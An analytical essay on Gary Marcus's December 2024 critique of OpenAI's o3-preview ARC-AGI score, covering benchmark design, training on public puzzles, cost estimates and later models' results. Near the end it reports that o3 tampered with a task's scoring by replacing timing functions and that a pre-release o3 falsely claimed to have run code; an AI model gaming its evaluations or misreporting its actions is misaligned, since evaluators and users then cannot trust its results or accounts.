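# Gary Marcus's December 2024 verdict on OpenAI's o3 and ARC-AGI, and how it held up

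## The o3 announcement and what Marcus said about it

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests meant to measure how well a person or machine handles unfamiliar problems. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that a preview of its new model o3 had scored up to 87.5% on the original test, ARC-AGI-1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from earlier that year, had scored 5%. Some observers took the jump as a sign of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can learn and do the full range of things people can. Definitions of AGI differ, and part of the dispute is about which one to use. Over the next two days, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published two essays arguing that OpenAI had not shown AGI.

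### What an ARC puzzle asks

François Chollet, a computer scientist, introduced the puzzles in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts that he meant ARC to measure general intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with a "before" and an "after" in each pair. The same rule turns every "before" into its "after", and the solver has to work out that rule and apply it to a new grid.

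The blogger Simon Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, picked out one puzzle that o3 missed and that he could solve at a glance. In a simplified version, the "before" grid is seven squares by seven, with a blue square at each end of the fourth row. One red rectangle straddles that row, and another lies in the top two rows. In the "after" grid, a blue line joins the two blue squares, the rectangle it crosses has turned entirely blue, and the other rectangle is still red. The solver must then apply the same rule to a new grid, where the blue squares are at the top and bottom of a column. The rule that works for both grids is to join the blue squares and turn any rectangle the line crosses blue, while "paint the fourth row blue" fits only the first.

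Chollet wanted problems that recall would do little to solve. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell lists the assumptions behind the design in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024). A solver should need only basic notions such as objects, shapes, symmetry and spatial relations, with little or no practice on ARC itself. One to four demonstrations should be enough for each puzzle. Chollet also suggested that an intelligent system should use computation sparingly on a new task.

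Of the 1,000 puzzles Chollet made by hand, 400 are public training puzzles, 400 are public evaluation puzzles, 100 are fully private and 100 are semi-private. The semi-private set exists because commercial models run on their owners' computers, so testers have to send the puzzles there. ARC Prize, the nonprofit Chollet co-founded to run the tests, does not publish these puzzles but uses them in official tests of commercial models.

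The average person solves most of the puzzles, but not all of them. Mitchell cites an early estimate of about 85% for average human accuracy, based on parts of the training set. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the tests, puts the average at 76%. Some comparisons give a human score of 100%, which means only that at least one person solved each puzzle.

Language models barely improved on ARC for four years. Chollet's account of the o3 test, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), lists scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020, near 0% for GPT-4 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Programs written specially for ARC did better. According to Mitchell, competition winners had reached at most about 35% on the private set by early 2024, and that year's entrants raised the figure to about 55%. Chollet adds that a large ensemble of low-compute competition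 programs could reach 81%. The private and semi-private sets contain different puzzles, so these scores are not exactly comparable with o3's. Still, they show that the size of o3's jump depends a good deal on whether it is measured from GPT-4o or from the best specialised programs, a point Marcus would raise.

### The scores of 20 December

OpenAI announced o3 on the last day of "12 Days of OpenAI", a series of daily announcements before Christmas. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, joined the livestream to present ARC-AGI, according to Coconote's transcript. OpenAI also reported results on other benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that can take professionals hours or days. On FrontierMath, o3 scored just over 25%, while existing models scored under 2%. The public could not try the model. OpenAI billed the day as a preview and offered safety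 researchers early access. The version that ARC Prize tested, now known as o3-preview, never went on sale, and the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model.

On the 100 semi-private puzzles, o3-preview scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. (The scores aren't whole numbers because some puzzles have more than one test grid.) As Mitchell understands the procedure, each sample is an independent attempt at the puzzle from the same prompt. OpenAI then submitted the most common answer.

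Such a vote can raise the score even when most attempts are wrong. Suppose a model finds the right grid in three attempts out of ten and spreads the rest across many different wrong grids. In six attempts, the right grid may turn up once or not at all, and lose the vote. In 1,024 attempts, it will turn up about 300 times and win easily. The vote doesn't help on puzzles where the model's most frequent answer is wrong.

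Voting is one way of using test-time compute, the computation a model does while answering rather than during training. A network that reads handwriting needs a lot of training and then almost no computation per character. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had no training but did an enormous search at every move. Mitchell places o3 between them because it has a trained language model at its core but also writes out a chain of thought, a long series of intermediate steps in words, before answering.

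ARC Prize's figures show that the additional computation went into more attempts, not longer ones. The six-sample run used 33.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), and the 1,024-sample run used 5.7 billion. Both averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt, but the larger run made some 170 times as many attempts. o3-preview's error rate on the test was about 24% in the smaller run and 12.5% in the larger one.

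### Chollet's double verdict

Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that everyone would have to revise their intuitions about what AI could do. He did not think brute force explained it, since no amount of more computation would have got GPT-4 to that score.

In his view, ordinary language models store millions of small procedures absorbed from human writing, and a prompt retrieves the one that fits. He thought such a model could reach any level of skill on familiar tasks but couldn't assemble a new procedure for a new problem. He guessed that o3 does assemble new procedures, by searching through possible chains of thought while another model rates them. OpenAI had not disclosed the method. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whom Mitchell quotes, thought the talk of search was misguided and that o3 could be a single language model generating text from start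 to finish.

Chollet thought o3 had limits even if his guess was right. Its procedures would be written in ordinary language, so it could not test them by running them as computer programs. It would have to rely on a model's judgement of them, which may be wrong on unfamiliar tasks. He also believed that o3 depended on chains of thought that people had written and labelled.

He did not think o3 was AGI. It still failed some very easy puzzles, including about 9% of the public evaluation set even with 1,024 samples. He expected more trouble on ARC-AGI-2, a harder test in the same format that ARC Prize was preparing. He wrote that early data suggested o3 might score below 30% on it even at high compute, while a smart person could score over 95% without training. His criterion for AGI was that nobody could still devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

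Goldman (2024) reported the news for Fortune that afternoon in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'*, under a headline ending "Is this AGI?" But in a post collected by Zvi Mowshowitz in *o3, Oh My*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown thought people were making too much of the ARC score.

### Marcus on the day after the demo

Marcus is a professor emeritus at New York University. Hoffmann introduces him in *'Not on the Best Path'* as one of the best-known skeptics of generative AI. Since the late 1990s, Marcus has argued that neural networks, the technology behind models like o3, generalize well to problems similar to those they were trained on but badly to problems that differ from them. Success on problems unlike the training examples is called out-of-distribution generalization.

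Marcus wrote in his first essay, *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*, that OpenAI had revealed o3 "yesterday", which dates the essay to 21 December. He called the best results, including the ARC score, "truly impressive", but complained that people outside OpenAI could check very little. The company had chosen what to show, and no outsider had tested the model across different kinds of problem, with the arguable exception of Chollet and his partner on one task. Marcus recalled earlier OpenAI demonstrations, such as a robot hand solving a Rubik's Cube in 2019, that had led to nothing the public could use.

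Shortly before the livestream he had posted three predictions. He reproduced them in the essay as a picture, and his commentary gives their sense, which was roughly as follows:

1. People would be amazed at first.
2. Once they could dig in, they would find o3 reliable for some kinds of problems and not for others.
3. It would do best in areas such as mathematics, where a developer can generate practice problems in bulk, and less well on open-ended tasks.

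Marcus counted the predicted amazement as already confirmed, but the rest of the prediction could not be tested until people could examine o3 closely. He noted that nearly everything in the demo was mathematics, coding or ARC-style puzzles, and that he had seen no evidence of o3 working reliably on open-ended problems. He also argued that OpenAI would have called the model GPT-5 if it had been robust across most problems.

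In the same essay, Marcus called o3 "insanely expensive" and cited two estimates he had seen. One put each call to the system at $1,000, and the other put the most accurate version at about 1,000 times the price of hiring people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. He qualified the comparison with "at least for now", but added that even if the price fell a thousandfold, o3 would still fall short of the science and engineering graduates at the top of the ARC chart. He could not see how the economics would work, but he did not forecast what o3 would cost later.

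Marcus argued that passing ARC may be necessary for AGI but is not sufficient, and credited Chollet with having been clear about this. He expected AI influencers, and perhaps some companies, to claim in 2025 that AGI had arrived, mostly without defining it. He thought basic problems remained unsolved, chiefly out-of-distribution generalization, but he did not say that AGI would never come.

### The postmortem

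A row broke out later on 21 December over a note in Chollet's report: OpenAI had trained the tested model on 75% of ARC's public training puzzles. Mowshowitz preserves Marcus's first reaction, a post saying that this, if true, raised serious questions about "yesterday's announcement". In the follow-up essay, *o3 "ARC AGI" postmortem megathread*, Marcus dates the row itself to "yesterday", so the essay belongs to 22 December. He numbered his points:

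1. The test should never have had "AGI" in its name, as Brenden Lake of New York University had said. It leaves out factuality, compositionality (the ability to combine known parts into new wholes) and common sense.
2. OpenAI's video should have made clear what the model had trained on. An ordinary viewer could have concluded that it took the test cold.
3. Training on what Marcus believed to be hundreds of public examples is not comparable to what people need, although such training is not unusual in the field.
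4. Seen in that light the result was disappointing. Marcus quoted Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, who had hoped that a system near AGI would not need training for a particular test.
5. OpenAI's chart and Chollet's both omitted rival results, notably work from Jacob Andreas's laboratory at MIT that fell about halfway between o3 and OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o1. The advance over the field therefore looked larger than it was.
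6. The most informative experiment would have tested the same model without the ARC training, and nobody had run it. Chollet publicly agreed that it was needed.
7. Critics who put his objections down to personal bias were being dishonest, since researchers at several institutions shared them.

Marcus called ARC a fine addition to the field's benchmarks, said it had been administered legitimately, and did not accuse anyone of breaking its rules. He objected to the impression OpenAI had given and concluded, "What we saw is not AGI." He also said that nobody could compare o3 directly with people without the missing experiment, and that o3's importance would stay unclear until outside scientists had examined it.

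The postmortem does not discuss cost. Marcus came closest to forecasting it around New Year, in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, where he said that o3 would probably be quite expensive. He predicted with medium confidence that few companies and even fewer consumers would adopt it at wide scale, because of its price and its robustness relative to that price. He also stood by his three pre-demo predictions, which he now said he had made an hour before the demo.

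The forecast that o3 would "potentially" score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 was Chollet's, not Marcus's, and it rested on ARC Prize's own early testing. Marcus's first essay includes it in a long quotation that he introduced as the most important part of Chollet's report, and he plainly endorsed the passage.

| Essay | Claim in brief | Describes or predicts | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art of the demo | o3 costs far more than people, "at least for now" | Describes December 2024 | Cost per puzzle for o3-preview and for paid workers |
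| Art of the demo | Reliable for some kinds of problems and not others | Predicts | Broad outside testing of the released o3 |
| Art of the demo | Out-of-distribution generalization remains unsolved | Describes December 2024 | Performance on problems unlike those in training |
| Art of the demo | Passing ARC is not sufficient for AGI | Neither; a point of logic | A system that passes ARC and lacks other abilities AGI requires |
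| Art of the demo, quoting Chollet | o3 may score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 | Predicts (Chollet's forecast) | o3's score on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Postmortem | Training on public puzzles rules out a direct comparison with people | Describes December 2024 | The same model without the ARC training |
| Postmortem | The charts left out rival results | Describes December 2024 | Scores published by other groups at the time |
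| Postmortem | "What we saw is not AGI" | Describes December 2024 | A stated definition of AGI, applied to o3 |
| 25 AI Predictions | Few will adopt o3 at wide scale, because of price and robustness | Predicts | Price and use of o3 during 2025 |

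## Whether the released o3 matched the December score, and at what cost

### What the ARC training could have done

Marcus's main complaint in the postmortem was about o3-preview's training on ARC puzzles. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the model on 75% of the public training set, or 300 puzzles, so his guess of "hundreds" was right. OpenAI gave no further details. Marcus also thought that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had added to the confusion by saying that the company hadn't targeted the test.

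The rules allowed solvers to practise on the public training puzzles. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) explains that these puzzles are meant to show the format and teach the basic notions behind the test. It rates the training puzzles easy and the evaluation puzzles hard. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a solver can't pass by memorising the practice set. ARC Prize also had not published the 100 puzzles behind the headline scores. Some competitors had practised more heavily. One team, MindsAI, trained its model on the public evaluation puzzles as well as on artificial ones.

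Marcus accepted that the test had followed the rules, so the remaining disagreement is about comparisons. Comparing o3-preview with the specialised competition programs seems fair, since their developers used ARC puzzles too. The comparison with GPT-4o's 5% is less fair. *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that other general models had not practised on ARC puzzles, so their scores mean something different.

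The comparison with people depends on what o3-preview learned from its 300 training puzzles. Chollet and his co-authors hold that children learn the concepts behind ARC before about age four. The training may only have taught o3-preview what a human solver already knows, plus some familiarity with grids written as numbers. But it may also have taught the model a set of typical ARC rules, which someone taking the test for the first time wouldn't know.

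Testing the same model without the ARC training would have helped to settle this. Marcus's objection would have been much weaker if that version had scored close to 75%, but if it had scored closer to o1, the December result would have seemed much more likely to come from practice. ARC Prize revised its report as late as December 2025, and the report still noted that ARC Prize had not tested a version without the ARC training.

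The small gap between o3-preview's public and semi-private scores is some evidence against plain memorisation. ARC Prize regards a result as overfit (too closely fitted to puzzles the solver could have seen) if the two scores differ by more than ten points. o3-preview's scores differed by seven points with six samples and by four with 1,024. But this check would not detect a general skill at ARC-style rules, which would raise both scores.

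### The rival results missing from the charts

The main rival that Marcus found missing from the charts was a method from Jacob Andreas's lab at MIT. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which lets a model keep learning during the test.

For a puzzle with three demonstration pairs, the system hides one pair, has the model predict its "after" grid from the other two, and adjusts a small set of the model's parameters to bring the prediction closer to the correct grid. It repeats this for each pair and on rotated, flipped or recoloured copies of the puzzle. The model then answers the real question on several transformed copies, and the system chooses the final answer by vote. It restores the original parameters before the next puzzle.

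The team started with a model of eight billion parameters, small by current standards, and trained it on artificial ARC-like puzzles. That model scored 18.3% on the 400 public evaluation puzzles, and test-time training raised the score to 47.1%. The team then applied its method to another group's model and combined the result with that group's code-writing system, which raised the score to 61.9%. Marcus later cited this result as 61%. The combined system scored only 47.5% on the semi-private set, and the gap between the two scores was wide enough to count as overfitting under ARC Prize's rule. Akyürek and colleagues suspected that the semi-private puzzles differ more from the training puzzles than the public ones do.

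The 18.3% score is also relevant to the training dispute. Practice on ARC-like puzzles was not nearly enough by itself to give this model a high score. But o3-preview was a very different model, so this is only a hint about how practice affected its score.

Marcus was about right to place the MIT result halfway between o1 and o3 on the semi-private set. o1-preview, an early version of o1, scored 18% and o3-preview scored 75.7%, so the midpoint is about 47%. He could have cited a stronger rival, Jeremy Berman's entry on ARC Prize's public leaderboard, which scored 53.6%. o3-preview's six-sample run beat Berman's entry by 22 points and GPT-4o by 71.

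So the omission mattered, but there was a case for the charts, since Berman and the MIT group had built systems for ARC while OpenAI was presenting a general-purpose model. ARC Prize also hadn't hidden the rival systems, which were on its public leaderboard.

### What ARC Prize found in April 2025

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and ARC Prize published its test results six days later in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). The released o3 scored 41% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 at low effort and 53% at medium effort. The effort setting controls how long the model reasons about a puzzle, whereas the December settings had changed the number of attempts. At medium effort, o3 returned answers for 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. It was still the strongest public model ARC Prize had tested. Models that write a single chain of thought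 had tended to score no higher than about 30%.

At high effort the model mostly timed out. It answered 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right, or about 30 puzzles. That 82% isn't directly comparable to the December scores, because the 37 puzzles were relatively easy. Earlier answers were right more often than later ones, and the unanswered puzzles tended to be ones that models using less computation had also failed.

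Counting the 63 missing answers as wrong, as the leaderboard rules require, would give the model about 30%. That is lower than its score at low effort and mostly reflects the timeouts. Counting them as right would give about 93%. ARC Prize expected a complete run to score below 82%, but it couldn't say by how much, and it left the result off the leaderboard.

The best usable score was therefore 53%, about 23 points below o3-preview's six-sample result. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, the released model was smaller than o3-preview and had less test-time compute. OpenAI had also added image input and tuned the model for chat and other product uses. The company said it had not trained this model directly on ARC puzzles, although ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely because so many of the puzzles are public.

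Any of these changes could have lowered the score. The difference in compute was probably large. ARC Prize reported that the released o3, at medium effort, cost $2.52 per puzzle on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Neowin's *OpenAI slashes o3 price by 80%* (2025) gives the model's launch price as $40 per million output tokens, so $2.52 would buy at most 63,000 tokens. The six-sample run in December used 335,000 tokens per puzzle. The two figures come from different tests, but the released o3 seems to have used about a fifth as many tokens, or fewer.

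A smaller model may also do less with each token, and a model without the ARC practice may waste some of them. OpenAI changed all of this at once, so nobody outside the company can divide the 23 points among the causes. For the same reason, the April test can't replace the missing experiment on an o3-preview without ARC training. Blaming the whole drop on the ARC training means assuming that a smaller model with much less compute would score just as well.

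### Marcus's charge that the demo "doesn't readily replicate"

Marcus drew a harsher conclusion from the April results in *OpenAI's dirty December o3 demo doesn't readily replicate*. He quoted Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, who said that the high-effort test had used up a budget of more than $50,000 and returned results for fewer than half of the puzzles. Marcus wrote that none of the models OpenAI had released under the o3 name could reliably do what the company had shown in December. He said he was getting "Theranos vibes", a reference to the blood-testing company that collapsed in a fraud scandal.

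On ARC, Marcus was right about the product. The o3 that OpenAI sold scored much lower than the one it had shown in the livestream, and OpenAI invited confusion by using the same name for both. This supports his general warning from December that demos shouldn't count for much until outsiders can try the product.

The April test showed that the December result did not carry over to the model people could buy. It was not a failed replication, because replicating the December result would require running o3-preview again with the same number of samples, and OpenAI never released that model. ARC Prize had itself tested o3-preview, on puzzles it had not published, and did not withdraw the scores. The April results give no reason to think that the December measurement was wrong, let alone fraudulent.

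Marcus also got a comparison wrong. He gave o3's medium-effort score as 56%, though ARC Prize published 53%, and suggested that MIT's 61% was arguably better "if the measures are the same". The measures differed, because MIT's 61% came from the public evaluation puzzles and o3's 53% from the semi-private ones, where the MIT system had scored 47.5%. Berman's 53.6%, also from the semi-private set, would have supported Marcus's point that the released o3 was hardly ahead of the specialised systems of 2024.

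### What the December run cost

An ARC score doesn't mean much unless you know what it cost to achieve. ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* put this bluntly: "Naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science." In their 2024 report, Chollet and colleagues estimated that a search program built around GPT-4o could reach 85% if it wrote, tested and debugged about 100 million candidate programs per puzzle. That would cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. The estimate is slightly at odds with Chollet's claim that more computation could not have got GPT-4 to o3's score, though he was presumably thinking of the model answering on its own.

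OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so nobody outside the company knows what a customer would have paid for it. ARC Prize knew how many tokens each run had used and had to guess the price. The high-compute run came to 57 million tokens per puzzle, against 335,000 for the six-sample run. ARC Prize has assumed three different prices:

| Assumed price per million tokens | Adopted | Six samples, per puzzle | 1,024 samples, per puzzle | 1,024 samples compared with a person at $5 |
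|---|---|---|---|---|
| About $60 | December 2024 | $20 | $3,420 | 684 times |
| About $600 | March 2025 | $201 | $34,200 | 6,840 times |
| $80 | December 2025 | $27 | $4,560 | 912 times |

The first price follows from ARC Prize's original figure of $6,677 for the six-sample run on the 400 public puzzles, which used 111 million tokens. The second is the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model, which ARC Prize switched to in March 2025. Knoop explained the change in a TechCrunch article that BusinessGhana reprinted as *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. He thought o1-pro was a closer match because of the amount of test-time compute, but still called its price a proxy. The change led to headlines such as *OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025), where the cost per puzzle rises from about $3,000 to about $30,000. The third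 price is that of o3-pro, a more expensive version of the released o3.

Because of the revisions, some sources mix prices from different dates. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*, for example, gives about $200 per puzzle for the small run, based on the March price, and $3,400 for the large one, based on the December 2024 price. ARC Prize's own table still has one row at the March price, next to others at $80.

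ARC Prize says it paid people $5 per puzzle. By that standard, the estimate Marcus passed on, that o3 cost 1,000 times as much as a person, was good at the first price, though a little high, and very close at the latest one. At the March price it was too low by a factor of nearly seven. His other figure, $1,000 per call, fits less well. If a call means one of the 1,024 attempts, it cost between about $3 and $33, and if it means a whole puzzle, at least $3,420.

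The thousandfold figure applies only to the most accurate version, as Marcus said when he introduced it, but in the next sentence he dropped the qualification and wrote of "something 1000 times more expensive than average humans". The six-sample run cost four to five times as much as a person at the first and latest prices, and about 40 times as much at the March price. It scored 82.8% on the public evaluation puzzles, above the average human score of 60.2% that Akyürek and colleagues cite. Most of the "insane" expense went toward the last 12 points on the semi-private set.

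### How the price of a similar score fell

The released o3 was much cheaper to use than these figures might suggest. OpenAI cut its price from $40 to $8 per million output tokens in June 2025, less than two months after launch. Neowin noted that before the cut, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had offered nearly the same performance at a quarter of the cost. Marcus's New Year prediction that o3 would be quite expensive was therefore partly right at launch, but much less so by the summer.

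His prediction that few people would adopt it is harder to judge. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) cites Altman as saying that about 7% of ChatGPT's free users had tried its "thinking" mode. That share is small, but it doesn't measure o3 use or show whether price, reliability or lack of interest kept the others away.

Other models soon reached moderately high ARC-AGI-1 scores at low cost. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 65.7% at $0.51 per puzzle, and xAI's Grok 4 scored about 68% at about $1. Both models scored lower than o3-preview did with six samples, but they also cost less to run.

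By June 2026 the high-compute score was cheap as well. ARC Prize's thread *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (1 June 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 88.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low setting, for $0.67 per puzzle. That is about the score o3-preview had reached with 1,024 samples. From the latest estimate of $4,560 for o3-preview, the price had fallen by a factor of about 6,800 in a little over 17 months, halving roughly every six weeks. The factor is about 5,100 from the $60 price and about 51,000 from the $600 price. Opus 4.8 also cost less than a seventh of what ARC Prize had paid people.

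Marcus's qualifier "at least for now" was accurate, and it limited his complaint about the cost to the present. He also said that o3 would trail the graduates on the chart even if its price fell a thousandfold. That would take the price from $4,560 to $4.56, roughly what a person costs, and the actual fall was much larger.

The scores rose too. Two people who tried the original private puzzles got 97% and 98%. Opus 4.8 fell short of both, reaching 92.5% at its most expensive setting, for $2.33 per puzzle. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, at 98.5% in an entry dated 9 June 2026. Marcus's remark was about o3, but newer models have nearly closed the gap he had in mind on this test. The comparison is inexact because the human scores come from a different set of puzzles.

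Chollet's forecast did better, and on ARC-AGI-1 it came true. In the December report he called o3-preview uneconomical but expected the cost of a given level of performance to fall dramatically over the following months and years. He told readers to plan for such abilities to become competitive with human work "within a fairly short timeline".

Some of the fall may reflect models' growing familiarity with ARC. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, Chollet and colleagues gave it grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC's colour code does. They took this as strong evidence that ARC data were well represented in the model's training, and argued that models can now overfit to the format without having seen the hidden puzzles. They could not tell whether the exposure was deliberate or how many points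 it added. If Opus 4.8 had similar exposure, Marcus's objection to o3-preview's practice would also apply to the $0.67 score.

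## How far o3 generalized, and what later models did

### The argument from practice

Marcus's broader case against o3 was also about practice, but it did not depend on the 300 ARC puzzles. In his first essay, Marcus reasoned roughly like this:

1. Neural networks do better on problems that resemble their training data than on problems that don't.
2. Nearly everything in the December demo was mathematics, coding or ARC-style puzzles.
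3. Such problems are predictable enough that a developer can generate them in bulk and train a model on them beforehand.
4. A model could therefore do very well in the demo without getting any better at unfamiliar problems.
5. So the demo gave no reason to expect o3 to work reliably on open-ended tasks, where nobody can prepare the practice problems in advance.

This argument is about missing evidence, and it leaves open whether o3 would fail on open-ended tasks. It is also hard to test, because OpenAI said very little about o3's training data. Whenever o3 solves a problem that looks new, a critic can suppose that the training data contained something similar.

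ARC's unpublished puzzles avoid part of this difficulty, but developers can generate ARC-like puzzles in bulk too. Chollet and colleagues report that NVARC, which won ARC Prize's 2025 competition, relied heavily on artificial training data. Marcus therefore had reason to group ARC with mathematics and coding. A better test of his argument would use puzzles that o3's practice on ARC-AGI-1 hadn't prepared it for.

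### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

ARC Prize launched such a test, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. It uses the same coloured grids as the original and still allows two attempts at each answer, but the rules are more complicated.

Part of ARC-AGI-1 had turned out to be open to brute force. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, report that the entries in a 2020 competition had between them solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly by searching through large numbers of candidate programs. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* adds that most of the old puzzles needed only one or two steps of reasoning. For the new test, ARC Prize (2025) dropped every puzzle that a 2020 entry had solved and designed new ones around the weaknesses of reasoning models. These models could consistently find a single rule that applied to the whole grid. They had trouble with puzzles like the following:

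- **Several rules at once.** In one puzzle, the solver crops the grid to a framed area, resizes the coloured objects and puts each one in the hole that has its shape.
- **Steps that build on each other.** The solver places objects one by one, and the position of each depends on where the previous one went.
- **Rules that depend on context.** The solver stacks shapes at one side of the grid, and a cue such as the colour of their outline decides which side.
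- **Symbols defined inside the puzzle.** Coloured rectangles with holes in them tell the solver which colour to give to shapes with the same number of holes.

ARC Prize also tested 407 members of the public on candidate puzzles in a conference room, and paid them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. According to the launch figures, the average tester scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2. The paper reports that testers solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% when the results are averaged by puzzle. Occupation, programming skill and experience with puzzles made no clear difference.

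ARC Prize's leaderboard also lists a "human panel" at 100%, because ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two testers had solved. The 60% average is the fairer comparison for a single model, though Chollet had expected a smart person to score over 95%.

### o3's score on the new test

The released o3 solved almost none of ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize measured 1.9% at low effort and 2.9% at medium effort, or between two and four of the 120 puzzles. At high effort, the model answered only 15 puzzles and got about one right (6%), and ARC Prize considered that run too incomplete to count. Chollet and colleagues generally treat scores under 5% as noise, so the low- and medium-effort results mean little by themselves. A program-search entry from 2020 scored 1.6%.

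Chollet's forecast that o3 might score under 30% was about o3-preview, for which ARC Prize has only an estimate. Based on o3-preview's results on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles that had carried over to the new test, ARC Prize estimated that the model would score about 4% at its low-compute setting. With very high compute, at thousands of dollars per puzzle, it might reach 15–20%. The forecast was therefore probably right for o3-preview, and it was right by a wide margin for the released model.

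The average human tester scored 64% on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 60% on ARC-AGI-2, while o3 at medium effort fell from 53% to 3%. If o3 had learned to work out unfamiliar rules the way people do, it should have kept much more of its score. Its trouble with combined rules also fits Marcus's remark in the postmortem that the original test left out compositionality.

But ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are longer as well as less familiar. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says that people take about five minutes on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle and 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, although the 2025 study measured an average of 2.7 minutes for ARC-AGI-2. On a long puzzle, a model can understand the rule and still make a mistake or run out of time. ARC Prize had also chosen kinds of puzzle it had seen reasoning models fail, so some drop was to be expected. The result shows that o3's skill at ARC-AGI-1 did not carry over to harder puzzles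 in the same format, but it doesn't show how much of the failure came from unfamiliar rules.

### o3 outside ARC

The released o3 again did worse than the preview on FrontierMath, the set of unpublished mathematics problems in the December demo. According to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025), Epoch AI, the research institute that built the benchmark, published its own test of o3 on 18 April. The model scored about 10%, compared with the roughly 25% OpenAI had reported.

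The two figures aren't directly comparable. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article, notes that OpenAI may have used an older set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. The released o3 was also a smaller model than the preview.

OpenAI had also commissioned 300 problems that form the core of FrontierMath, as Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. This became widely known only after the demo, and Fortune (2025) reported it as a reason to scrutinise OpenAI's claims. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

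Even 10% was a large advance on models such as GPT-4, which had scored under 2%. The problems were new and very hard, so the score is some evidence of generalization within mathematics. It can't settle Marcus's argument, because he expected o3 to do best in mathematics.

o3 also did well on the software tests in OpenAI's system card for the released model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that o3 could complete tasks that take people about an hour and a half, with a 50% success rate. OpenAI (2025) says that this exceeded other public models and METR's own projections. But METR caught o3 cheating in about 1% of attempts. In one test, where o3 had to make a piece of code run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by replacing the timing functions to record an implausibly short time.

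The system card also has figures on hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. OpenAI asked o3 and its predecessor o1 short factual questions from two collections, PersonQA (about people) and SimpleQA (about many subjects).

| Test | Model | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% |
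| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% |

OpenAI's explanation is that o3 makes more claims overall, so it gets more right and more wrong. The PersonQA figures fit this. If both columns are shares of all the questions, o1 left 37% unanswered and o3 only 8%. Of the 29 extra points, 12 were correct answers and 17 were wrong, so declining to answer would have been better in most of those cases. Willison (2025) thought the result interesting but not worth the dozens of headlines it got, partly because OpenAI had shared few details about PersonQA.

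Transluce, a research lab, found that a pre-release version of o3 often claimed to have done things it could not do, such as running code on a laptop.

Hallucinations and invented actions are failures of reliability that reveal little about generalization, since a model can get a familiar fact wrong or give a false account of how it solved an ordinary problem. They do support Marcus's prediction that people would find o3 reliable for some kinds of problems and not for others. But that prediction was easy to get right, because it fits almost any AI system and he didn't say how much o3's reliability would vary.

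### The scores after o3

ARC-AGI-2 did not stay hard for long. These were some of the best scores on it after April 2025:

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Released o3, medium effort | 2.9% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
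| 2 September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |

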